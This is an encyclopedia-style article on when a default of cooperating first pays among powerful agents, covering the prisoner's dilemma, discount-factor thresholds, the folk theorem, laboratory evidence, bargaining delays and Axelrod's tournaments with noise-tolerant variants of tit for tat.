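# Cooperation as a default among powerful agents: when it pays, when it fails and how to avoid being exploited

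## What is a cooperative default?

A cooperative default is a standing policy of cooperating first with other agents and stopping only on stated grounds, such as a betrayal. The agents may be people, firms, states, AI systems or whole civilizations. An agent that starts by cooperating sometimes gives up a gain it could have taken. Most of the thinking about cooperative defaults comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and some comes from moral philosophy and the theory of war. Much of that work is about whether an agent that cares only about its own goals would do better by starting from cooperation than by picking the best-looking option each time.

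Brian Tomasik's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) illustrates the problem with a university fair for altruistic groups. One club promotes the text editor Emacs and another promotes Vi. Each can work on the fair's shared logistics (publicity, tables, refreshments) or on its own booth. An hour on logistics brings in more visitors and yields 10 new email signups for each club. An hour on a booth yields 15 signups for the club that does the work and none for the other. Because each club thinks the other does harm, it subtracts half a point for every signup the other gets.

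Each club can choose by ordinary cost-effectiveness reasoning, as a charity does when it compares two programs by results per dollar. An hour of logistics is worth 10 − ½ × 10 = 5 to the Emacs club, and an hour on the booth is worth 15, so the club works on the booth. The Vi club reaches the same conclusion by the same calculation. If each club has one hour, the results are as follows, with the value to Emacs first.

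| | Vi helps with logistics | Vi works on its own booth |
|---|---|---|
| **Emacs helps with logistics** | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| **Emacs works on its own booth** | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Both clubs do the sum correctly and act on it, but they get 7.5 each when they could have had 10. Whatever Vi does, Emacs gains 10 by moving to its own booth. But Vi loses 12.5, because it gets 10 fewer signups and loses half a point for each of the 5 extra signups that go to Emacs. When both clubs move, each gains 10 from its own choice and loses 12.5 from the other's, so each ends up 2.5 worse off. The same problem would arise if the clubs didn't dislike each other and counted only their own signups. Each would get 20 if both helped and 15 if neither did, while a club that worked on its booth as the other helped would get 25 and leave the other with 10.

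### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two arrested robbers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997), the robbers are held in separate cells and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, they face only token firearms charges. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

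To defect is to take the option that gains at the other side's expense. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T (temptation), and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Each player gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. A game with these payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. At the fair the values are 20, 10, 7.5 and −2.5, in that order. Later examples use the usual textbook values of 5, 3, 1 and 0 unless they state others.

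With the textbook values, defection is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better move whatever the other player does. It earns 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own move. If both players switched to cooperation, each would get 3 instead of 1. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Both players can see the improvement, but neither can bring it about alone, because a player who switches while the other keeps defecting drops from 1 to 0. Taking turns at defecting would not help either, since each player would average 2.5 (the mean of T and S), which is less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

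Historians usually credit the discovery of the prisoner's dilemma to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on military strategy. In 1950 they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into the constant defection that the equilibrium predicts. John Nash, who had devised the equilibrium concept, replied that people's behavior over a hundred linked rounds does not show what would be rational in a single round.

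The players in the dilemma need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when members of a group rationally pursue goals of any kind, they may all achieve less than if they had not pursued them individually. Two charities can face the dilemma, just as two robbers can. The players need not be equals either. The inequalities compare each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs, so a large state and a small one can face the dilemma together even if one has a thousand times more at stake.

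### Helping when it is cheap

Tomasik proposes, as a rule of thumb, that a group should help people with different moral goals when it can help them significantly while giving up little, and should pass up small benefits that would significantly harm them. The rule applies more strongly when the other side is powerful and stops applying when the other side defects. He offers several arguments, which he calls weak, including reputation, the human habit of returning favors, and the likelihood that the same groups will meet again.

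Tomasik starts with an ideal case to work out how small the giver's loss must be for helping to be worthwhile. Suppose that the giver loses C by helping and the receiver gains B, and that the two can make fully enforceable agreements and transfer value freely. Then the giver should help whenever B is larger than C, since the receiver can make up the loss of C and the two can divide the surplus, B − C. In real dealings, the receiver may cheat, fail to notice the favor, or assume that the giver simply likes its cause. Tomasik gives no threshold for how small C must be relative to B under these conditions and says that it depends on the existing norms and enforcement.

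We can use the numbers from the fair to get a rough idea of how much the leaks matter. The Emacs club loses 10 by helping and gains 12.5 if Vi helps. So helping is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that Vi helps by more than 80 percentage points (10 ÷ 12.5), which is a lot to expect of a rival. If the club lost only 1 by helping, a rise of just over 8 points would be enough. The fair therefore illustrates the dilemma well but the heuristic rather poorly, because the heuristic is most plausible when the helper gives up only a small fraction of what the recipient gains.

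Cooperation can be a single move, as at the fair, but more often it means agreeing on terms. Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, uses the word for both ordinary decency toward others and willingness to compromise with people who hold different values. He gives the example of two factions that could each secure 80 percent of their aims by compromise and would get far less by fighting for all of them. Even a fight that wasted nothing, at equal odds, would give each an expected 50 percent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* graphs this comparison. A straight line shows what each side can expect from a winner-takes-all contest at different odds, and a curve shows the available compromises. Where the curve rises above the line, both sides can do better by compromising. This happens when each can concede things that matter little to it and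 much to the other.

### Four policies

Now suppose the fair is held every year. The Emacs club could adopt any of four policies toward Vi, which lead to different results depending on whom it faces.

| Policy | Conduct at the fair | Yearly value against a club with the same policy | Yearly value against a club that never helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Helps every year | 10 | −2.5 |
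| Cooperate first and reciprocate | Helps in the first year, then only if Vi helped the year before | 10 | −2.5 once, then 7.5 |
| Calculate case by case | Works on the booth, if it uses the simple sum | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Always defect | Works on the booth every year | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Always cooperating invites exploitation, in which one side keeps gaining from the other's willingness to cooperate. A Vi club that never helps would gain 20 a year at Emacs's expense and have no reason to change. Reciprocity, which makes one's own cooperation depend on the other side's past conduct, limits that loss to one year. The best-known version is tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. Martin Nowak, a mathematical biologist at Harvard, makes the same distinction in Harvard Gazette's *Choosing partners or rivals* (2018): a player with what he calls a partner strategy always starts by cooperating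 but does not cooperate all the time.

The serious alternative to reciprocity is to calculate whether to help in each case. A club that extended the simple sum to include Vi's reaction next year would often decide to help this year after all. It would then behave much like a reciprocator until its estimates favored betrayal. But those estimates may be wrong. Vinding argues that people are biased against cooperation because they like to show devotion to their own cause and to oppose an outgroup where their friends can see it, though he allows that conformity and fear of confrontation can push the other way. Tomasik warns that predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If an Emacs club expects no help from Vi and so gives none, it may well get none next year. Outsiders also cannot easily rely on an agent whose conduct depends on a private calculation. None of this proves that calculating does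 worse in general, but it gives an agent some reason to lean toward cooperation before it starts calculating.

### What makes it a default

The closest model for a cooperative default is a legal presumption. *On the Normativity of Presumptions* (2022) describes a conception, named after Whately, in which people keep a supposition until someone gives a good enough reason to drop it. The burden of giving that reason falls on whoever wants to depart from the supposition. In *Edna Ullmann-Margalit on Presumptions and Defeasability* (2000), the philosopher describes a presumption as a general bias with an implicit "unless-and-until" clause. For example, Anglo-American courts treat a mother's husband as the father of her child unless and until the facts of the case indicate otherwise.

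She distinguishes rebutting a presumption from revising it. Evidence in a particular case can rebut a presumption, which still holds in every other case. People can also revise the presumption itself, because it was a poor idea or because circumstances have changed. For cooperation, this means that one betrayal by Vi is a reason to stop helping Vi, but not to stop helping the other clubs at the fair. If first offers of help failed with most clubs, year after year, that would be a reason to change the policy.

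An agent with a cooperative default starts by cooperating, even if it loses something at first. The default is therefore stronger than a tie-breaker, which decides only between otherwise equal options. But it is weaker than a duty, which would hold even toward an agent that had cheated. Tomasik calls his version "a weak ethical injunction" and ranks it below the injunctions against lying and stealing, partly because everyone sometimes has to act against someone else's interests.

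A cooperative default matters most when an agent has little evidence to go on. In *Trust, Distrust, and in Between*, Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes not trusting someone from distrusting them, and a person may lack sufficient reason to either trust or distrust. A presumption lets that person act anyway. It could be a presumption of distrust, whose defenders can argue that misplaced trust does more harm than misplaced distrust. Ullmann-Margalit has a test for such choices, which she applies to a presumption in favor of gathering more knowledge. By that test, a cooperative default has to bring better results over the long run than a default of distrust, and better results than weighing each case afresh.

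Much depends on when an agent should stop cooperating. The most obvious case is when the other side defects, though Tomasik would have help resume once the other side cooperates again. Vinding adds cases where the other side is aggressive or where cooperation has become harmful overaccommodation. As an example of overaccommodation, Tomasik cites Barack Obama's attempts to compromise with congressional Republicans, in which, in his reading, Democrats repeatedly made concessions and got nothing back. Cooperation may also not be worthwhile for small matters, where negotiating a deal and checking that the other side has kept it can take more effort than the deal is worth. An agent can also stop cooperating without retaliating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an optional prisoner's dilemma in which players may decline to play, for a payoff between those for mutual defection (P)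 and mutual cooperation (R). Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, because either player would do better by declining to play.

An agent should decide in advance the conditions under which it will stop cooperating. If it can find new reasons to defect at every meeting, it is deciding case by case rather than following a default.

### Powerful and long-lived agents

Mistakes at the fair do little harm. The university can step in, the worst result is a short mailing list, and there is another fair next year. Powerful states have less of this protection, and the AI systems and distant civilizations discussed in more speculative writing might have none.

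Powerful agents first lack a superior authority. Two robbers could contract to stay silent if a court would enforce the agreement, but great powers have no such court, and theorists of war count this lack of enforcement among its causes. In *The emergence of cooperation among egoists* (1981), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described the general problem as cooperation in a world of egoists without central authority, and named international politics as one field where it arises. Such agents may still have norms, which *What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay on the standards that advanced civilizations might share, defines as standards that last because several parties expect one another to comply. The essay calls it domination when a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with negligible effort or loss. Reciprocity is a weak safeguard under domination, because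 the weaker side has little to withhold.

Larger stakes make cooperation both more valuable and riskier. A powerful agent can often give help that is trivial to it and valuable to the other side, which is where Tomasik's heuristic is strongest, and a powerful neighbor's goodwill is worth more than a weak one's. But being able to stop cooperating after a betrayal helps only an agent that survives it. The Emacs club can survive a year at −2.5, but a state that disarms first and is then overrun has no second round in which to reciprocate, so it needs protection in place before it cooperates. With governments and large organizations, as Tomasik observes, the effects of a policy change are also diffuse, and it is hard to tell a concession from something the other side was going to do anyway.

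Long-lived agents should have more reason to cooperate, since favors have more time to be returned, but only if the agents meet often enough. According to *What can we say about the cosmic host*, delays across interstellar distances could be so long that even repeated contact amounts to a single interaction, and civilizations would have to settle their policies in advance.

Advanced agents might be able to bind themselves in ways that people cannot. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reviews earlier work on agents that can read each other's source code and can therefore cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A simple program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If an agent rewrites its copy to cheat, the programs no longer match, so the other one defects. The paper cautions that full transparency is often unrealistic, though partial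 transparency is common. The essay on the cosmic host leaves open whether commitments between civilizations light-years apart could be credible. Agents that cannot make such commitments give something up when they cooperate, and only their later dealings might make up for it.

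## When is the long-run gain worth the short-run cost?

Whether helping first is worthwhile depends on the payoffs and on the agent's discount factor, δ. This is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 counts as 9 when it comes one round later and as 8.1 when it comes two rounds later. The discounting may reflect impatience or a 10 percent chance each round that the relationship ends.

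Take two players who both follow the harshest form of reciprocity, the grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect forever. Few agents would want this policy where an honest mistake can look like a betrayal. But no punishment in the prisoner's dilemma is heavier, so the grim trigger gives the lowest δ at which mutual cooperation can last. A player who faces it can keep cooperating, which earns

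R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ),

or defect now and live with mutual defection afterwards, which earns

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5 with the textbook payoffs and (20 − 10) / (20 − 7.5) = 0.8 at the fair for the Emacs and Vi clubs. In the textbook game, a betrayer gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. At the fair, a betrayer gains 10 once and loses only 2.5 in every later year, because two clubs that both work on their booths do nearly as well as two that both help. Even without discounting, it would take four years of retaliation for the losses to match the gain. If the clubs discounted only because the fair might close, they would need to expect at least five fairs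 on average for cooperation to be worthwhile, compared with two rounds in the textbook game.

Mutual help is hard to sustain at the fair in large part because the clubs dislike each other. If they counted only their own signups, the threshold would be 0.5. If each counted a rival's signup as a full point lost, mutual help would be worth no more than mutual booth work, and the clubs would not sustain it however patient they were.

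The formula's δ is a discount per round, so it depends on the time between rounds. An agent that discounts the future by 2 percent a year has a δ of 0.98 if it meets the other side every year, but only about 0.36 if they meet every fifty years. Slow detection also makes cooperation harder to sustain. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models treaties between states and includes the time a state needs to notice and answer a violation. If a club could cheat for two years before its rival noticed, it would get T twice, and the required δ at the fair would rise from 0.8 to about 0.89. The formula also assumes that the betrayed side can still retaliate, which it can't if the first attack destroys it.

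### Many possible equilibria

When δ is above the threshold, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is permanent defection, because neither player gains by cooperating if it expects the other to defect in every round. The folk theorem shows that there are many other equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong version of it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. For any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each of two players more than its reservation value, some equilibrium gives them those payoffs if they are patient enough. A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold it. In the prisoner's dilemma this is P, since a player who always defects never gets less.

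Earlier versions of the folk theorem either relied on threats that the punisher might not want to carry out or assumed that players valued future payoffs as much as present ones. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players, if either player deviates, both punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreed conduct. If the players are patient, retaliation can therefore work without lasting forever.

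The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach. Two players with the textbook payoffs could settle into a pattern in which one cooperates in every round and the other only in every second round. The steady cooperator averages 1.5 and the other averages 4. If the steady cooperator rebels, both may drop to 1, so it is better off accepting the exploitation. With permanent retaliation as the threat, this pattern is an equilibrium if the players are patient enough (δ of about 0.85 or higher). A cooperative default can still help, because when several equilibria are available, each side's expectations about the other's opening move help determine which one they reach.

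### A known last round

Suppose the clubs know that the fair will run exactly ten times. In the tenth year, helping can't lead to help later, so both clubs work on their own booths. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to help in the ninth year either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. If everyone knows when the game ends, constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome, however long the game and however patient the players.

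People often cooperate in such games anyway. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), showed that uncertainty about the other player can make this rational. A small doubt can be enough, as a calculation with the textbook payoffs illustrates. Suppose n rounds are left, with no discounting, and a player gives probability p to the other being a committed tit-for-tat player and otherwise expects constant defection. The player could cooperate until the last round, or until the other side defects, and defect from then on. Compared with constant defection, this earns 2n − 2 more against the tit-for-tat player and 1 less against the defector. It is better whenever p is above 1 / (2n − 1), which is just over 5 percent with ten rounds left and 0.5 percent with a hundred.

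The doubt also gives an opponent who is not committed to any strategy a reason to imitate a tit-for-tat player for most of the game, because an early defection would reveal that it isn't one and end the other side's cooperation. It defects only as the end approaches. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behavior well. Doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible, and *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough.

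But the effect of doubt about an agent's rationality depends on which kind of irrationality others suspect. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that varying the suspected kind can produce any of the equilibria of the endlessly repeated game, including the bad ones, even if the probability of irrationality is arbitrarily small. So it helps a cooperative agent if others suspect that it will always reciprocate, but it may hurt if they suspect that it will keep cooperating even when exploited. Unraveling is also a more serious worry when one side can see the end coming, for instance because it expects soon to be strong enough to do without the other.

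### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can set δ by ending the game at random, with a known probability that each round is followed by another. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled data from such experiments to see when people cooperate, since the theory allows so many answers. Their main data set covers 15 papers, 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices, and includes one-shot games, where δ is 0.

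Experiments around 1980 found only a modest effect of δ, but their participants played just one repeated game under each set of conditions. Participants in the newer experiments played many, mostly with new partners. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the pooled data to estimate how many people would cooperate in the first round of the game used in the early experiments. In that game, the gain from betraying a cooperator (T − R) and the loss from being betrayed (P − S) are each half the gain from mutual cooperation (R − P).

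| Chance of another round (δ) | First repeated game | Seventh | Fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

The threshold for this game is one third. Experienced players respond much more strongly than novices to how long the game is likely to continue. Across all the experiments, when δ was below the threshold, the share of players who opened with cooperation fell from 34 percent in the first game to 14 percent in the seventh. Above the threshold, it stayed at about half. So patience below the threshold nearly rules out cooperation, but patience above it does not ensure cooperation. Three versions of the game with a δ of 0.875 were all above the threshold. In one, 86 percent of experienced players opened with cooperation, but only 30 and 35 percent did so in the other two, where the temptation and the loss from being betrayed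 were larger.

Part of the explanation lies in the payoff S, which does not appear in the threshold because the derivation assumes that the other side will cooperate. A player who is unsure has to consider the cost of being wrong. Economists use a stricter test, risk dominance, which asks whether the grim trigger would beat constant defection if the other player were equally likely to use either. In the report's notation, the condition is

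δ ≥ (T − R + P − S) / (T − S).

This raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 in the textbook game and from 0.8 to about 0.89 at the fair. By the seventh repeated game, 56 percent of players opened with cooperation where δ passed the stricter test and 16 percent where it did not. Rates were high only where δ was well above the level that test requires. With δ at 0.9, cooperation is the better bet if the other side's chance of reciprocating is above about 6 percent in the textbook game and 44 percent at the fair.

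The evidence that people respond to an open-ended future, rather than just a long one, is less consistent. Dal Bó ran games of fixed length as controls in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, and Dal Bó and Fréchette report that his participants cooperated significantly more when the end was random. A later public-goods experiment found no such difference in overall contributions, though contributions fell more steeply as the end approached when participants knew when it would come. Fear of betrayal probably matters more for governments, because they have to guess the payoffs and the chance of another round, both of which participants in these studies knew.

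### Reputation and norms

An agent can lose more by betraying a partner when other agents are watching. Suppose the Emacs club deals separately with Vi and three other clubs, on the same terms, and all four will stop helping it if it betrays any one of them. It still gains 10 by betraying Vi, but it then loses 2.5 a year from each of the four partners, so the required δ falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If the club can betray all four in the same year, the required δ returns to 0.8, because the gain also quadruples. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) likewise emphasizes that the scope for cooperation depends on who meets whom, what they know and which punishments they can use.

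Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, have applied this reasoning to themselves. *Doing good together*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which gives them career advice, warns against "single-player" analysis, which leaves out how others will react, as the clubs' simple sum did. The guide recommends norms of honesty, helpfulness and compromise, and being willing to withhold aid from people who break them.

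Schubert and Cotton-Barratt (2017) argue in more detail for considerateness, by which they mean treating people in personal dealings as those people would like to be treated. They concede that its direct effects are small, since friendliness may do little more than briefly improve someone's mood. The larger benefits are indirect. A considerate person gains a reputation that makes others willing to deal with them, and raises trust within their community, so its members spend less effort protecting themselves from one another. Outsiders also judge the community by its members. Vinding thinks this affects recruitment, because people worry about what their associations signal about them, and warns that needlessly provocative altruists may make their own values a target for revenge.

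Much of this is plausible but hasn't been measured, and Schubert and Cotton-Barratt call their analysis cursory. Laboratory experiments give some support to the idea that cooperation spreads. In the data that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, people were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, even though they were usually now playing with someone new. Betrayal presumably spreads in the same way, so it also harms people who had no part in it.

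Schubert and Cotton-Barratt also list drawbacks. A considerate agent forgoes quicker ways of getting results, such as showing donors only the favorable evidence about a charity. Helping with every trivial request will bring more of them, and giving in to unreasonable demands may teach people to make bigger ones. Kindness to someone who behaves badly can reward the behavior. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt would accept withdrawing friendliness or cooperation from such a person, preferably with an explanation, but would keep honesty and integrity, because people treat a lapse in either as evidence of how an agent behaves in general. They compare considerateness to an investment, and the case for it weakens if most of what matters will happen in the next few years.

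### Holding out for better terms

In the calculations so far, cooperation is a single known option. But states usually have to negotiate its terms, and they disagree about which are best. Fearon accepts that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but argues that it can also make one harder to reach.

In his model, two states can choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one, so each waits for the other to give in. Until one does, they go without the benefits of cooperation. Once they settle, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the deal fixes the payoffs for mutual cooperation. They have no reason to bargain seriously if neither deal would be enforceable. When both would be, the more the states care about the future, the longer they hold out, because each values the years of benefits from its preferred deal more and minds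 a year's delay less.

Fearon gives an example in which the better deal is worth 1 a year to a state, the worse deal is worth 0, and each state loses 5 a year while there is no deal. In the most wasteful equilibrium, if leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year, the expected delay is one year, with a 63 percent chance of agreement within that year. At a discount rate of 2 percent, his formula gives an expected delay of five years and only an 18 percent chance of agreement in the first. At either rate, the delay takes up about 9 percent of the discounted future. But the losses from waiting cancel, on average, everything that either state could hope to gain by winning the contest, so both would do better to toss a coin at the start.

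Fearon's main historical case is the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union could expect to face each other for decades, which should have favored arms control, yet they continued a costly arms race. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes this as a decision to hold out for better terms. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded instead that most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could conceivably get, in which case there was no mutually acceptable deal to delay. Verification was also an obstacle in the 1950s. Once satellites had made it easier, the main difficulty in the talks that led to the 1972 arms treaty was deciding which weapons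 to count and at what levels to cap them.

Trade negotiations fit the argument better. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the decisive concessions came only when the American negotiators' authority was about to expire. But Fearon points out that states seldom bargain seriously over deals they expect to collapse, so enforcement is a bigger problem than the record of negotiations suggests.

The model's weakest assumption is that only two deals are possible. When bargainers can offer any compromise and know each other's preferences, standard models usually have them agree at once. When they have private information, whether a longer future lengthens the delay depends on the equilibrium. Fearon also could not measure leaders' discount rates, so he compared issues by how long an agreement would probably last. Border disputes and civil wars often drag on, while governments agree quickly on short-lived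 interventions in currency markets. These issues differ in many other ways, so the comparison only weakly supports his explanation.

Even so, the argument shows that a cooperative default needs to cover more than keeping agreements. An agent could keep every agreement it signed and still waste years negotiating the terms. If it always conceded at once to avoid the delay, it would always get the worse deal, and others would learn to wait for it to give in. A shorter agreement leaves less to fight over, but it also gives each side less to lose by cheating. Equal terms may be a better remedy. In Fearon's model, a more equal deal between equally powerful states is easier to enforce, because the side with the worse terms has more reason to break it.

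## How should a cooperative agent answer an apparent betrayal?

An agent that cooperates first will sometimes meet defection, so it needs a policy for responding. Researchers have looked for rules less harsh than the grim trigger but safer than always cooperating. They began by running tournaments between computer programs.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, Robert Axelrod invited academics and members of the public to submit programs to two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the textbook payoffs. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. The first tournament had 14 entries and matches of a fixed length. The second had 63 entries, and Axelrod kept match lengths secret so no program could plan a betrayal for the last round. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won both tournaments.

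Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to five traits. It is nice (never the first to defect), provocable (it retaliates at once), forgiving (it cooperates again as soon as the other side does), simple, and not envious (it doesn't try to outscore its opponent). *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) points out that tit for tat never finishes a match ahead of the other player. It won the tournaments because it did well together with most of its opponents.

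*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restored the surviving code for the second tournament and ran it 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the reruns, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won about 31 percent. The field suited tit for tat because entrants knew that it had won the first tournament, and many designed programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. On average, the programs cooperated on 75 percent of moves.

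When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer programs, tit for tat fell out of the top 16. Borufsen's program came 16th, the best result of the original entries. It plays much like tit for tat, but it has ways to end a cycle of retaliation. Every 25 moves it also checks the opponent's record and switches to defection if the opponent seems random or mostly hostile.

*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) tested Axelrod's advice on a much larger scale. The study ran about 45,600 tournaments, each among 3 to 195 randomly chosen programs. Some tournaments had noise (a chance that a move is switched to its opposite), and some had matches that could end after any round. No program did well in every kind of tournament. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), an earlier analysis of the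 same data, found that tit for tat typically finished about a third of the way down the table in tournaments like Axelrod's.

| Axelrod's advice | Revision by Glynatsi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Don't be the first to defect | Still good advice when there is no noise or matches are long |
| Reciprocate both cooperation and defection | Retaliate more readily in short matches, and be more generous when there is noise |
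| Don't be envious | Be a little envious |
| Don't be too clever | Clever programs can do well |
| (none) | Cooperate about as much as the other players do on average |

The two reversals are weaker advice for states or firms than they look. Ten of the 15 best programs in the standard tournaments were trained by machine learning against programs from the same collection. The successful "envious" programs probably gained by exploiting weak opponents while cooperating with strong ones. That is safer in a tournament than elsewhere, because no program can observe how its opponent has treated others. An agent with a reputation to lose would damage its other relationships by doing the same.

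Across all the programs, those that cooperated more often after a betrayal tended to rank lower, even in tournaments with noise. Yet the winners of noisy tournaments did forgive, often about half the time. Both findings can hold if many of the weaker programs forgave too much.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

Tit for tat's main weakness is that it retaliates against accidents. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, have been cooperating and A defects by mistake in round 2.

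| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates, copying B | Defects, copying A | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects, copying B | Cooperates, copying A | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates, copying B | Defects, copying A | 0, 5 |

The players now take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Only another mistake can break the pattern. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, mutual cooperation returns. If the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both go on defecting until a further mistake starts the alternation again.

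In the long run, the players spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternating betrayal and a quarter in mutual defection. Each averages

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

This is the simple average of T, R, P and S, which the players could also get by tossing coins. Rarer mistakes delay the decline but eventually lead to the same average.

Knight and colleagues also reran Axelrod's second tournament with noise on 1 percent of moves. Cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent, and tit for tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. The winner cooperated on 61 percent of moves, slightly less than the average program. The rerun is a harsh test of the original entries, since their programmers had no reason to prepare for noise.

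### Forgiving without inviting betrayal

The simplest repair is to forgive at random. Generous tit for tat, which Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund published in 1992, always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with some probability g after the other player defects. A higher g ends feuds sooner but reduces the penalty for betrayal, so g has an upper limit.

Consider first an opponent that betrays the generous player once and then returns to cooperating. It gains T − R from the betrayal. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs the opponent R − S. The betrayal doesn't pay if (1 − g)(R − S) is at least T − R, so g can be at most 1 − (T − R) / (R − S). An opponent that always defects instead gets T whenever the generous player forgives and P otherwise. That averages no more than R if g is at most (R − P) / (T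 − P). To deter both opponents, the player takes the lower limit:

g = min{1 − (T − R) / (R − S), (R − P) / (T − P)}.

With the textbook payoffs, the formula gives the smaller of 1/3 and 1/2, so the player can forgive one defection in three. After a mistake between two such players, there are on average two retaliations before one of them forgives. The player doesn't need to guess whether a defection was deliberate, because at this rate even a betrayal disguised as an accident brings no profit.

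The formula assumes that players don't discount the future. At the fair between the Emacs and Vi clubs, both limits are 1/5 if the clubs are fully patient. At a discount factor of 0.8, the lowest that can sustain mutual help, the limit falls to zero. An agent therefore has less room to forgive a partner that is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon.

Win-stay, lose-shift, which Nowak and Sigmund published a year later, repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and changes it after P or S. If A and B both use it and A defects by mistake, A gets 5 and defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and return to cooperation after only two rounds, but B bears the loss from A's mistake. Over those rounds, A gets 6, as it would have with steady cooperation, and B gets 1.

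Contrition divides the loss more fairly. If player A defects by mistake, contrite tit-for-tat has A keep cooperating while player B retaliates once, and then both cooperate. Each gets 5 over the two rounds of mistake and retaliation, instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation. This works only if both players know who made the mistake. If B misreads A's cooperation as a defection, A regards B's retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates in turn, which starts a cycle of retaliation. For states that rely on incomplete intelligence, such misreadings may be a larger problem than accidental defections.

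Another option is tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. The table compares all these rules over a long match with the textbook payoffs and no discounting.

| Rule | Average with a copy of itself when mistakes are very rare | Own average against a constant defector | The defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit for tat (g = 1/3) | Close to 3 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
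| Win-stay, lose-shift | Close to 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Contrite tit for tat | Close to 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for two tats | Close to 3 | 1 | 1 |

A constant defector gains at the expense of generous tit for tat, but it would earn more by cooperating. Win-stay, lose-shift is more vulnerable because it tries cooperation again after every round of mutual defection. Against it, a constant defector averages 3, the same as from mutual cooperation, and at the fair it would earn more by defecting (13.75 against 10). Tit for two tats handles a constant defector well but can be exploited by an opponent that defects every second round, which averages 4 and leaves the tolerant player 1.5. Contrite tit for tat gives a cheat no lasting gain, but it depends on both sides agreeing about what happened.

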